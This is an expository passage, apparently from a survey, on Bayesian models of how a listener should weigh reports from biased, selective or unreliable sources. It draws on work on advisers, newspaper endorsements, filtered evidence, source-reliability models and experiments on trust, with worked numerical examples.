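The second term covers a witness who is both mistaken and lying, and so tells the truth by accident. The formula assumes that mistakes and lies are spread evenly over the other tickets. Laplace points out that people more easily mistake a ticket for one that resembles it, and that a liar may have a motive for choosing a particular ticket. He thought it would be very difficult to include all such considerations in a formula.

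### Reports against the reporter's belief

In all these models, a believer's unfavourable report deserves more trust than her favourable one. A rule based only on the distance between her credence and the listener's, such as O'Connor and Weatherall's, must discount both equally.

A listener should not expect a biased colleague's report to raise or lower her credence on average. Suppose a colleague who believes E makes no errors, reports honestly with probability 0.6, and otherwise reports in favour of E regardless of the evidence. If the listener's credence in E starts at 0.5, she will hear a favourable report 70% of the time, which raises her credence to 0.71. The other 30% of the time, her credence falls to 0. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.5, the same as her starting credence. If the listener expects the report to make her more confident, she isn't discounting favourable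 reports enough.

Political scientists and economists have studied the same asymmetry in advice. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models a policy maker considering a project worth p + ε to her, where p is her own leaning towards it and ε is an unknown quantity, equally likely to lie anywhere between −t and t. An adviser who knows ε values the project at a + ε and recommends it whenever that is positive. After a recommendation, ε must be between −a and t, so its expected value is (t − a)/2. After advice against the project, ε must be between −t and −a, with an expected value of −(t + a)/2. If t = 1 and the adviser leans in favour by a = 0.6, a recommendation raises the policy maker's estimate of ε from 0 to 0.2, while advice against the project lowers it to −0.8.

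The policy maker might do best to choose a biased adviser. Suppose her own leaning is also 0.6. If a neutral adviser tells her the project is bad, she lowers her estimate of ε to −0.5. The project's expected value to her is still 0.1, so she goes ahead, as she would have without the advice. If an adviser who shares her leaning calls it bad, the expected value falls to −0.2 and she drops it. Letterie and Swank show that, when she needs nobody else's approval, her best adviser is one whose leaning matches her own.

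Their model builds on one by the political scientist Randall Calvert, who showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out sources that lean her way, even when biased advice is no easier to get and she takes no pleasure in it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to harmful consequences in a way that neutral advice cannot.

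These results are about decisions, but a listener who only wants an accurate estimate should usually prefer the neutral adviser. In the example with t = 1, the neutral adviser's message leaves an expected squared error of about 0.08 in the estimate of ε, compared with 0.17 for the adviser who leans by 0.6. The biased adviser's error is larger because she rarely says "bad", which is very informative, and often says "good", which is not very informative.

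An adviser's disposition can also depend on whom else her listener consults. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed but politically aligned one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to exclude the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser. A listener in such a situation can't treat the reporting probabilities as fixed facts about the colleague.

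### Newspaper endorsements

Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, looked for the asymmetry among newspaper readers. In their model, a newspaper knows more than its readers about the quality of two candidates, and it endorses the Democrat if it rates the Democrat's quality, relative to the Republican's, above a threshold. A left-leaning paper has a lower threshold, so a reader who knows how it leans should learn little from an endorsement of the Democrat and much more from an endorsement of the Republican.

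The working-paper version, Knight and Chiang (2008), combines endorsement dates with daily polls from the 2000 and 2004 US presidential campaigns, in a sample of 32,014 people. The economists estimated each newspaper's probability of endorsing the Democrat from its ownership and how its readers intended to vote before the endorsement. For the 2000 campaign, they estimated 90% for the *New York Times* and 17% for the *Dallas Morning News*. They then compared readers polled before and after each endorsement. By their estimates, the predictable endorsements from these two newspapers each won over less than 1% of readers, while surprising ones from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* won over about 3%. These figures come from a single relationship fitted to all the newspapers, not from measuring each newspaper's effect separately.

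Knight and Chiang also tested whether readers respond to an endorsement regardless of who makes it. If readers ignored bias, an endorsement should have a positive effect even after accounting for its credibility. The estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, while credibility still mattered. If readers fully discount for bias, a slanted newspaper cannot systematically help its party, because the weak effects of its many endorsements for that party balance the strong effects of its few endorsements for the other.

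Another explanation may be that most of a partisan newspaper's readers have already made up their minds, leaving few to persuade. But Knight and Chiang found a larger effect of credibility when they looked only at readers who called themselves moderate. The result did weaken when they allowed each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend, and lost statistical significance when they estimated a newspaper's leaning from everyone in its market instead of from its readers. The study is fair evidence that people allow for the direction of a report, at least roughly, when a source's leaning is well known.

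### Withholding

A colleague who never misreads or invents anything can still mislead by choosing what to mention. Suppose she runs several independent trials and says "I had a favourable trial" if at least one succeeds, without mentioning the others or how many she ran. If she ran two, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the treatment works and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it doesn't. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.91/0.51 = 1.78 for H, compared with 2.33 for a single trial.

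| Trials she ran | Likelihood ratio of her report for H | Credence in H after the report | Credence in H if she says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Her report is true in every row, and the listener can be certain that the trial she mentions was favourable, but a credence of 0.7 in H is right only in the first row. With more than one trial, the result she mentions does not screen off her report from H, because whether she had a favourable result to mention also depended on the trials she left out.

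If the listener doesn't know how many trials there were, she can average the reporting probabilities over the possible numbers. If one, two and five trials are equally likely, and the number is independent of whether the treatment works, the average probability of a report is 0.87 if H is true and 0.55 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.59, so her credence in H rises to 0.61.

But the number of trials might depend on the results. A colleague who keeps running trials until one succeeds, and mentions only that one, will eventually make the same report whether or not the treatment works, so her report leaves the listener's credence in H at 0.5. If she also says how many failures came first, the listener can update on every trial without discounting any.

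### What silence tells the listener

The last column of the table shows the downside of a colleague's habit of announcing every success. If she would have announced any success, her silence means every trial failed. After five trials, her announcement would raise the credence in H only from 0.5 to 0.55, but her silence lowers it to 0.01. In *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, the economist Robin Hanson applies the same reasoning to car advertisements. He argues that it can be reasonable to think better of a car because its maker chose to show you an ad, but only if you think worse of the car when the maker chooses not to.

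Silence is much weaker evidence if the colleague may have had nothing to report. If the listener thinks it equally likely that she ran five trials or none, her silence lowers the credence in H only to 0.46. Someone who had run five trials would nearly always have at least one success to announce, even if the treatment didn't work, so her silence mostly suggests that she ran none. If the alternatives were one trial or none, the credence would fall to 0.43.

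### The clever arguer

The online forum LessWrong has long discussed withholding under the name "filtered evidence", which LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The discussion goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2007) essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, in which he imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to persuade you to buy a box that might contain a diamond. You can't inspect the box yourself. The arguer may not lie but can leave things out. He truthfully tells you that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have blue stamps. If you update on each true statement in turn, it seems that he can make you believe anything, provided there are enough signs for him to choose from.

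Yudkowsky, like Hutchison, says you should take account of how the speaker chose what to tell you. His example is a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing the results, it is 8/9. If she names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is about 0.59. If she always names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1/17.

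In the comments, Yudkowsky describes how your credence should change while the arguer is talking. It rises with each point he makes, because he might have had fewer, and drops sharply when he stops, because he might have had more. The same thing happens with a believer who has run five trials and lists her successes one by one:

| Successes listed so far | Credence in H while she may have more | Credence in H once she has finished |
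|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A commenter, Tom Breton, thought that your credence should instead start low, to compensate for the one-sided case you are about to hear. It would rise above 0.5 only if the case was stronger than you would expect if the two boxes were equally likely to hold the diamond. Another commenter, writing as "g", replied with the example of an arguer who is struck by lightning immediately after announcing his conclusion. You have heard no evidence, g argued, so your credence should still be almost exactly 0.5. The first row of the table is consistent with g's answer. The credence is 0.5 before the believer has listed anything, and it drops to 0.01 only if she finishes without listing a success.

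Yudkowsky also accepted g's point that your credence can fall before the arguer stops. People usually lead with their best arguments, so a weak first argument suggests that nothing better is coming. The table doesn't show this because every success in it is equally strong.

A critic's report can raise your confidence in what she is criticising. Suppose a sceptic has run five trials, would report every failure, and reports only one failure. The other four trials must have succeeded, so the listener's credence in H should rise from 0.5 to 0.93. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) discusses studies in which voters who liked a candidate came to like the candidate more after hearing something negative. The paper describes scenarios in which rational voters would do the same, though some researchers interpret the finding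 as motivated reasoning.

Courts deal with filtering by hearing both sides. In theory, one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but he doubts that this works for problems with many sides. It also works less well if the two sides may be inventing their evidence. Suppose a believer and a sceptic report on the same trial, and each is independently honest with probability 0.6 and otherwise invents the result she favours. If both report a favourable result, it must be true, since the sceptic would never invent one. If the believer reports a favourable result and the sceptic an unfavourable one, the listener's credence in E stays at 0.5. Two believers who both report a favourable result would raise it to 0.86.

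Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who is annoyed by an argument has probably taken a side already and knows the best evidence for it, so she has no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more of it. Suppose the listener has watched three of five trials succeed, which brings her credence in H to 0.93, and a truthful sceptic then tells her that the other two failed. The sceptic chose which trials to mention, but the listener had already seen the other three. She should therefore count both failures in full and return to 0.7.

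### When the filter is too hard to compute

So far the listener has been able to list everything the speaker might say and work out how probable each report is. Demski (2020), in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that this causes trouble for any agent that has to compute its credences. His argument concerns a listener who distinguishes X from "the speaker claims X", and who is certain that whatever the speaker claims is true. It runs as follows:

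1. The listener keeps an open mind about what the speaker will say, giving some probability to every pattern of claims that a computer could generate. In one such pattern, the speaker lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, one after another.
2. If the speaker does this for long enough, the listener can become more than 50% confident that this is the pattern.
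3. She then expects the speaker to claim each theorem eventually. Since she believes that every claim is true, she must already give each theorem a credence above 0.5, including the ones she has not heard yet.
4. If her credences in a statement and its negation add up to no more than 1, she must give the negation of every theorem a credence below 0.5. Her credences would then separate all the statements that the axioms prove from all those that they disprove, and logicians have shown that no algorithm can do this.

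No listener with computable credences can therefore meet all these conditions, although each looks reasonable by itself.

One reader of Demski's essay objected that the argument has little to do with honesty or filtering, and that the difficulty arises whenever a listener has to reason now about everything an endless process will ever produce. Demski conceded that the result would be better framed differently as a research contribution, but maintained that it is a problem for the orthodox Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence. An orthodox Bayesian who accepts a hypothesis accepts all its consequences at once, and cannot represent a consequence she has not yet worked out.

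Another reader suggested giving the listener incomplete hypotheses, which make predictions about some questions and none about others. She could learn that the speaker's answers are correct and use the ones she has already heard. She could separately learn to predict what the speaker will say. Only the combination is too hard to compute, and she can learn each part without learning the combination. This keeps much of what is useful about trusting an honest speaker, but the listener is no longer a standard Bayesian with a single probability for everything.

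Demski's argument needs an endless series of mathematical claims, but a colleague reporting on one trial has only two or three things she might say, and a listener can easily do the arithmetic for those. The listener is more likely to lack facts about the colleague. Hanson asked for facts of this kind in his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, where he wanted to know what filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply to the evidence they pass on.

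## Learning about the colleague from what she reports

A report is also evidence about the person who makes it. If a colleague reports a favourable trial of a treatment the listener thinks is useless, the listener has some reason both to believe her and to trust her less. Philosophers have built Bayesian models in which the listener revises her opinions of the claim and of the colleague's reliability together. How much the listener can learn from such a model depends on whether she has anything to check the reports against.

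### Reliable or random

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proposed a simple model of this kind for laboratory instruments. Applied to a colleague, the model has her reliable with probability r, in which case she reports exactly what the trial found. Otherwise she is a randomizer, who makes the report R with probability g whatever the trial found. For a single report, the arithmetic is the same as in the honest-or-invented model, but reliability is now a lasting trait that the listener can learn about. Trust here means the listener's probability that the colleague is reliable.

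The listener will hear R if the colleague is reliable and E is true, or if the colleague is a randomizer and happens to say it:

P(R) = r × P(E) + (1 − r) × g.

In the first case E is certainly true. In the second the report has no connection with the trial, so E keeps its prior probability. This gives

P(E|R) = [r × P(E) + (1 − r) × g × P(E)] / P(R),

P(reliable|R) = r × P(E) / P(R).

A reliable colleague reports E with probability P(E), and a randomizer reports it with probability g, so the report multiplies the odds that she is reliable by P(E)/g. Trust in her falls if P(E) is less than g, rises if it is greater, and does not change if the two are equal.

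Take a trial of a treatment that the listener is sure is useless, so that P(E) = 0.3, and suppose that her trust in the colleague starts at 0.6. The colleague reports a favourable result:

| g | Credence in the claim after the report | Trust after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

When g is 0.5, the listener's credence in the claim more than doubles even though her trust falls. When g is 0.1, an improbable claim raises her trust, because a randomizer would have been even less likely than a reliable speaker to make it. In this model, whether a surprising claim should lower our trust in the speaker depends on how likely an unreliable speaker would be to make it, so the common view that it should doesn't always hold.

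The colleague's own beliefs can affect g. It is 0.66 for the believer who invents results in the proportions she expects, and 0.34 for a sceptic who does the same. If P(E) = 0.5, a favourable report from the believer lowers the listener's trust from 0.6 to 0.53, while the same report from the sceptic raises it to 0.69. The sceptic's report is also better evidence for E.

Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report from the same source, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, sometimes lowers confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose that a striking result has probability 0.3 if the treatment works and 0.05 if it doesn't, that trust starts at 0.5, and that a randomizer would claim a striking result 90% of the time. One such claim raises the credence in H from 0.5 to 0.56, but a second, about another trial, lowers it to 0.53. Trust falls to 0.16 after the first claim and 0.05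 after the second, because a randomizer is much more likely than an honest colleague to report two striking results in a row. A second report can lower the credence in H only if g is larger than the sum of the result's probabilities under H and under not-H. For ordinary favourable trials that sum is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so a second favourable report always raises the credence in H.

They also compare asking one source twice about a result with asking two independent sources once each. Two sources are better whenever (1 − r)(1 − g) is below 1/2. If trust is low and randomizers seldom make the claim, asking one source twice is better, because a repeated claim is strong evidence that the source is not a randomizer. With r = 0.2, g = 0.1 and P(E) = 0.5, two matching reports from one source raise the credence in E to 0.96, and one report from each of two sources raises it to 0.92. Counting repetition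 as evidence makes sense for a thermometer that gives a fresh random reading each time, but a colleague who made up a result yesterday will remember it today, so her repeating it adds nothing.

Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, lists as one of the model's limitations that it treats unreliable sources as randomizers. A high g can represent a colleague who tends to give favourable reports, but no value of g can represent one who tends to report the opposite of what she found.

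### A range of reliabilities

Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson's model Laputa allows for that possibility. In *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, Vallinder and Olsson (2014) define a source's reliability as the probability that she tells the truth about a claim, given that she says anything about it. Reliability ranges from 0, for someone who always says the opposite of the truth, to 1. The listener spreads her credence over these values, and the mean of this distribution, M, measures her trust in the source.

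If c is her credence in the claim before she hears it, her new credence is

cM / [cM + (1 − c)(1 − M)],

and the new density at each reliability x is the old density multiplied by

[xc + (1 − x)(1 − c)] / [Mc + (1 − M)(1 − c)].

The numerator is the probability that a source with reliability x would make this claim, truthfully or falsely. Suppose the density is initially proportional to x, so M = 2/3, and the listener's credence in the claim is 0.3. Hearing the claim raises her credence to 0.46 and lowers her mean trust to 0.62.

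Vallinder and Olsson derive general rules from these formulas. Mean trust rises if the listener's credence in the claim was above 0.5 and falls if it was below. Her credence in the claim rises if M is above 0.5, stays the same at 0.5, and falls if M is lower. A listener who thinks a colleague is usually wrong will therefore become less confident of whatever the colleague says.

The two models coincide in one special case. If g is 0.5 and the Laputa listener considers only two reliabilities, 1 and 0.5, both give the same answers. Otherwise they differ in several ways:

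| | Reliable-or-random model | Laputa |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener is unsure about | Whether the source is perfectly reliable or random | How often the source tells the truth |
| A report lowers trust if | Its prior probability was below g | Its prior probability was below 0.5 |
| Can an unreliable source favour one answer? | Yes, through g | No |
| Can a source be worse than random? | No | Yes |
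| A source who contradicts herself about one claim | Cannot be reliable | May still be fairly reliable |

Laputa's threshold is always 0.5 because the model assumes that a source is as likely to be right when the claim is true as when it is false. A believer who turns some unfavourable results into favourable ones violates this assumption. Vallinder and Olsson say that they adopt it for simplicity and could relax it. They also assume that whether a source speaks does not depend on whether the claim is true, which excludes a colleague who keeps quiet about her failures.

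Both models assume that the source's reliability is independent of the hypothesis. This is usually reasonable, but *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives an exception. If it is true that people suffer from confirmation bias, then a person reporting on that hypothesis is less likely to be reliable.

### How accurate the trust updates are

Before a report, the listener's opinions about the claim and about the colleague are independent. Afterwards they are connected, because what the colleague said must be true if she is reliable. Merdes and colleagues distinguish global updating, which keeps track of this connection, from local updating, which carries forward only the new credence in the claim and the new trust in the colleague, as if they were still independent. Philosophers have mostly used global updating with Bovens and Hartmann's model, while simulations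 with Laputa have used local updating to save computation.

Local updating gives the wrong weight to further reports on the same claim. If the source makes the claim twice in the earlier case with P(E) = 0.3, r = 0.6 and g = 0.5, and a randomizer chooses afresh each time, global updating gives a credence of 0.75 in the claim and local updating gives 0.83. The local figure is higher because local updating uses the first report to make the claim more plausible, then treats the second as though that plausibility had come from another source. Local updating can also make the final answer depend on the order in which reports arrive.

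Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each heard ten reports from one source about a single claim. They varied both the source's true reliability and the proportion of cases in which the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each combination 1,000 times. The listeners started with a credence of 0.5 in the claim and a trust of about two-thirds in the source. Some used Laputa, some used a local version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, and some never changed their trust. The researchers measured accuracy by the squared distance between each final credence and the truth.

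The two learning methods were almost equally accurate, and neither did much better than leaving trust fixed. All three did badly with sources who were usually wrong, although Laputa can represent such sources.

Suppose a claim is false, the source always lies, and the listener starts with a credence of 0.5 in the claim and a trust of two-thirds in the source. The first lie raises her credence to 0.67 but leaves her trust unchanged, because a claim at 0.5 is neither expected nor unexpected. The second lie agrees with what she now believes, so her credence rises to 0.80 and her trust to 0.70. After the third lie, her credence is 0.90 and her trust is 0.75. The numbers would be the same if the source were honest and the claim true.

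Merdes and colleagues then set the listeners' starting credence to the true proportion of cases in which the claim held. This helped Laputa's listeners recognise unreliable sources when the proportion was close to 0 or 1, although large errors remained elsewhere. With good sources and extreme proportions, however, Laputa did worse than the other two methods, because its listeners relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports.

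Global updating avoids the miscounting, but Merdes and colleagues object that it makes learning about reliability irrelevant to the claim. One could process all the reports at once from the initial trust and get the same answer without using the revised trust. This is less of a problem when the colleague then reports on something else. Suppose her report about the useless treatment has lowered the listener's trust from 0.6 to 0.47, and she then reports a favourable trial of an unrelated treatment, for which P(E) and g are both 0.5. The listener's credence in the new result should be 0.74, rather than the 0.80 that the original trust would have given. Local updating is exactly right here, because the earlier claim has no bearing on the new one. The simulations could not show this benefit, since all ten reports concerned the same claim.

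In *When learning becomes impossible*, Asher and Hunter (2022) describe an extreme case of self-reinforcing trust. Their learner starts with a probability of 0.6 for a hypothesis on which a body of testimony is credible. Each new instalment has a probability of 0.8 under that hypothesis and 0.2 under its rival, so it multiplies the odds by four. The probability rises from 0.6 to 0.86, 0.96 and then 0.99 without any outside check, and under some further assumptions the learner ends up dismissing evidence from anywhere else. Asher and Hunter add that this can happen even if the instalments only repeat earlier content. But then the learner is making a mistake, because a source who has said something once is likely to say it again whether or not it is true. Vallinder and Olsson notice the same difficulty in Laputa and suggest interpreting each message as a claim to have a new, independent reason.

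### What reports alone cannot settle

Suppose that a colleague reports on a thousand trials of the treatment, and 70% of her reports are favourable. She could be reporting honestly on a treatment that works, or she could be reporting on a useless treatment and changing four in seven of her unfavourable results to favourable ones, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.7. If she chooses at random which results to change, both explanations give every possible sequence of reports the same probability, so another thousand reports would not help to tell them apart. Statisticians call this a failure of identification.

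The listener's conclusion therefore depends on her prior over dispositions. Suppose that she considers only these two dispositions, thinks them independent of H, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in H. The long record rules out an honest colleague with a useless treatment, who would report 30% favourable results, and a dishonest one with a working treatment, who would report about 87%. The listener's credence in H then equals her prior probability that the colleague is honest, whether that was 0.8 or 0.3.

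A more open-minded prior does not remove the problem. Suppose the listener thinks the colleague reports some fixed fraction of unfavourable results as favourable, with every fraction from none to all equally likely. The share of favourable reports could then be anywhere between 70% and 100% if the treatment works, and anywhere between 30% and 100% if it is useless. Any particular share above 70% is 7/3 times as probable if the treatment works as if it is useless, because the probability is spread over a smaller range. So if 80% of a very large number of reports are favourable, the listener's credence in H settles at 0.7, just as it would if she had watched a single favourable trial. It would settle at the same value if 95% of the reports were favourable.

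If the colleague errs only in the favourable direction, a long record below 70% still shows that the treatment doesn't work. But to conclude this, the listener must already have ruled out that the colleague sometimes errs in the unfavourable direction.

### Using one's own judgement as a yardstick

A listener usually has her own opinion about each result, and she might use it to test the colleague. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who learn whom to trust this way. They face a new question each period, with a numerical answer that nobody ever reveals. A source's accuracy is the correlation between its reports and the true answers. Its bias is the correlation between its reports and the answers that suit conservative ideology, excluding any correlation due to the true answers. Each person also reasons about the question herself,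 with her own accuracy and bias, but is certain that her bias is zero.

Over many periods she learns how closely a source's reports correlate with her own reasoning. She divides this correlation by the accuracy of her reasoning to estimate the accuracy of the source. In the long run her estimate is

trust = source's true accuracy + (her bias × source's bias) / her accuracy.

If she is unbiased, the second term disappears and she learns the source's accuracy correctly, however poor her own reasoning is. Even a slight bias can cause a large error. Suppose her accuracy is 0.2 and her bias is 0.1. She trusts a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 at 0.6. She trusts a slanted source that shares her leaning, with an accuracy of only 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, at 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7/0.2 = 0.65, so she prefers the slanted source. Someone with the same accuracy but the opposite bias would trust that source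 at −0.05. If her accuracy were 0.8, her bias would add only about 0.09 to her trust in the slanted source.

The error is larger when the listener's own judgement is poor, because even a perfect source would then agree with her only weakly. A little extra agreement, which might come from a shared bias, looks like strong evidence that the source is accurate. A listener who half-believes in the treatment and judges her colleagues' reports by her own impressions of the patients is therefore likely to overrate a colleague who also believes in it.

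Gentzkow and colleagues also consider people who are unsure how accurate their own reasoning is. The correlation between a person's reasoning and a source's reports shows only the product of the two accuracies, so the person's estimate of each one again depends on their prior. In this version, biased people can become overconfident but never underconfident. Consulting sources from both sides sometimes reduces their errors, but it can also leave them unchanged or make them worse.

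The assumption that people are certain of their own impartiality is strong, although the results still hold if people allow that they may be slightly biased. Gentzkow and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that a person with no such faith in her own reasoning or any other standard could never rule out that a source is perfectly accurate, worthless or always wrong.

### Outside checks

The best way to judge a source's reliability is to check its reports against what happened. Merdes and colleagues call this outcome-based estimation, in contrast to judging a source by one's own uncertain beliefs. Their example is pregnancy tests, because we eventually learn whether each result was right.

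A few checks of this kind can distinguish an honest colleague from a dishonest one, which thousands of reports cannot do. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the colleague is honest and has a working treatment or is dishonest and has a useless one. The listener picks one of the favourable reports at random and inspects the trial's records. If the colleague is honest, the records will confirm the report. If she reports four in seven unfavourable results as favourable, then four in seven of her favourable reports are false, and the records will confirm the chosen one with probability 3/7. Each confirmed report therefore multiplies the odds of honesty by 7/3. One confirmation raises the probability that the colleague is honest from 0.5 to 0.7, three raise it to 0.93, and five to 0.99. A single false report would show that she is dishonest. The listener has to choose which reports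 to check, since a dishonest colleague could easily supply five genuine successes.

Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibrating an instrument by comparing its results with those of more reliable instruments. A listener could similarly check one colleague's reports against a second colleague's if the listener had separate grounds for trusting the second. If the second colleague merely shares the first one's enthusiasm, their agreement is weak evidence that the first is reliable.

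The listener could also look at the colleague's reports on a treatment whose effect the listener already knows. If the treatment is useless, an honest colleague will report favourable results about 30% of the time and a dishonest one about 70%. This test works only if the colleague behaves the same way with both treatments, and she may have no reason to exaggerate the results of a treatment she doesn't believe in.

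### Whether people learn this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their beliefs about claims and speakers together. Participants read short scenarios in which, for example, a man recommended either plenty to drink or valium as a remedy for a severe cough. Some participants read that he was a clinical nurse specialist and others that he was a drug addict. In two experiments, participants rated from 0 to 10 how convincing the claim was, before and after learning who had made it. In two others, they used the same scale to rate how reliable the man was, before and after learning what he had claimed.

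| Experiment | Participants | Condition | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, rating the claim | 99 | Reliable source | +1.84 | 1.37 to 2.30 |
| | | Unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.15 to −0.29 |
| 2a, rating the claim | 79 | Reliable source | +2.23 | 1.76 to 2.70 |
| | | Unreliable source | −1.73 | −2.28 to −1.18 |
| 1b, rating the source | 131 | Expected claim | +0.45 | 0.18 to 0.74 |
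| | | Unexpected claim | −1.12 | −1.43 to −0.80 |
| 2b, rating the source | 79 | Expected claim | +0.51 | 0.20 to 0.83 |
| | | Unexpected claim | −0.20 | −0.64 to 0.22 |

Expected claims made people trust the speaker more in both experiments. Unexpected claims clearly reduced trust in the first experiment, but the second experiment's result for these claims was inconclusive. Participants were not certain that the unexpected claims were false, so they were reacting to their own expectations rather than to a known error.

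Another experiment, with 416 participants, never mentioned reliability. People read that they had overheard someone make an expected or an unexpected claim, and then rated a second, neutral claim by the same person. They found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Comparisons with a group who saw only the second claim were inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from expected claims raising trust and how much from unexpected claims lowering it.

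In Collins and colleagues' experiments, people became less confident in a claim after an unreliable speaker made it. Laputa can produce this effect and Bovens and Hartmann's model cannot, so Collins and colleagues conclude that Laputa fits their participants better. Merdes and colleagues mention that an argument from ignorance could also explain effects of this kind. For example, if the only person vouching for a remedy is a drug addict, people may suspect that nobody more reliable would vouch for it. The experiments also did not separately vary how likely an unreliable person would be to make each claim, so they cannot show whether people compare a claim's probability with g, as Bovens and Hartmann's model requires, or with 0.5.

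In these scenarios participants had no way to find out who was right. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, gave people feedback and watched them learn which sources to mistrust. Participants had to judge whether a blue or a green policy was better for an imaginary planet, after seeing how five experts at a news station voted. They dealt with four stations, for 28 rounds each:

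- At the helpful station, each expert endorsed the better policy with probability 0.75.
- At the random station, the probability was 0.5.
- At the opposite station, it was 0.25.
- At the blue-biased station, each expert endorsed blue with probability 0.9 when blue was better and 0.5 when green was better.

In the first experiment, 123 people learned after every round which policy had been better. By the end they followed the helpful station, gave little weight to the random one, and on average reversed the advice of the opposite one. They had more trouble with the biased station. If three of its five experts endorse blue, the probability that blue is better is only about 0.19, because a good blue policy would normally get more votes. Participants who saw three blue votes were close to undecided on average. This average response partly allowed for the bias, but most individuals responded to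 this station much as they did to unbiased ones.

In the second experiment, 111 people received only noisy feedback, from an independent panel whose experts were each right 75% of the time. They still learned to distinguish the helpful, random and opposite stations, though less well. In the first half of their rounds with the opposite station, its advice misled them into doing worse than chance. On average, they showed no sign of detecting the blue bias. The noisy feedback contained enough information to do better, since an ideal Bayesian learner would have done nearly as well with it as with full feedback.

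Schulz and colleagues also estimated what participants assumed about each station's experts at the start. On a scale where 0.5 means no better than chance, the average was 0.60 with full feedback and 0.68 with noisy feedback. Assuming that experts are better than chance is sensible if most sources are helpful, but it slows down learning about the ones that aren't.

Participants had the most trouble detecting the kind of bias that a listener worries about in a committed colleague. To detect it, they had to track two probabilities, one for when blue was better and one for when green was. The newspaper readers in Knight and Chiang's study seemed to allow for bias more successfully, but they already knew roughly which way their newspapers leaned.

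## Discounting a report by difference in belief

A listener who cannot check a colleague's reports may still know what the colleague believes. O'Connor and Weatherall propose a rule that uses only that knowledge, in which the further the colleague's credence in H is from the listener's, the less the listener believes the colleague's reports. They wrote the rule for computer simulations of scientific communities in which everyone reports data honestly, but they also defend it as a fair description of how scientists decide whom to believe.

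### The distance rule

Let d be the absolute difference between the two credences in H. A number m, the mistrust multiplier, sets how quickly trust falls as the two people move apart, and the discount x is d times m. When the colleague reports E, the listener's credence in E becomes

new P(E) = 1 − x(1 − P(E)),

and she puts this value into Jeffrey's formula to get her new credence in H. With x = 0 she believes the report completely, and with x = 1 her credence in E stays where it was. Anywhere in between, she moves a fraction 1 − x of the way from her old credence to certainty.

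Suppose the listener's credence in H is 0.5, her colleague's is 0.9 and m is 1, so the discount x is 0.4. A favourable report then raises the listener's credence in E from 0.5 to 0.8 and her credence in H to 0.62. If m is 2, the discount doubles to 0.8, and the same report raises her credence in E to only 0.6 and her credence in H to 0.54.

When m is above 1, d times m can exceed 1, and O'Connor and Weatherall try two ways of handling this. In the ignoring version, they cap x at 1, so the listener disregards anyone whose credence differs from hers by 1/m or more. In the anti-updating version, they let x exceed 1, and when it does, the colleague's report of E lowers the listener's credence in E, to a minimum of zero. With m = 3 in the example, x is 1.2, and the favourable report lowers her credence in E to 0.4 and her credence in H to 0.46.

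They reason that a responsible scientist has to assess her colleagues' reliability, and that one plausible way is to look at their past success in forming beliefs. Her own beliefs are her clearest guide to who has succeeded, so a colleague whose beliefs are far from hers looks unreliable. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018) gives a separate reason for the factor 1 − P(E). If the listener already thought E very probable, she should not come to think it highly unlikely just because someone she distrusts mentioned it. A listener who starts at P(E) = 0.95 ends at 0.96 with x = 0.8 and at 0.94 with x = 1.2.

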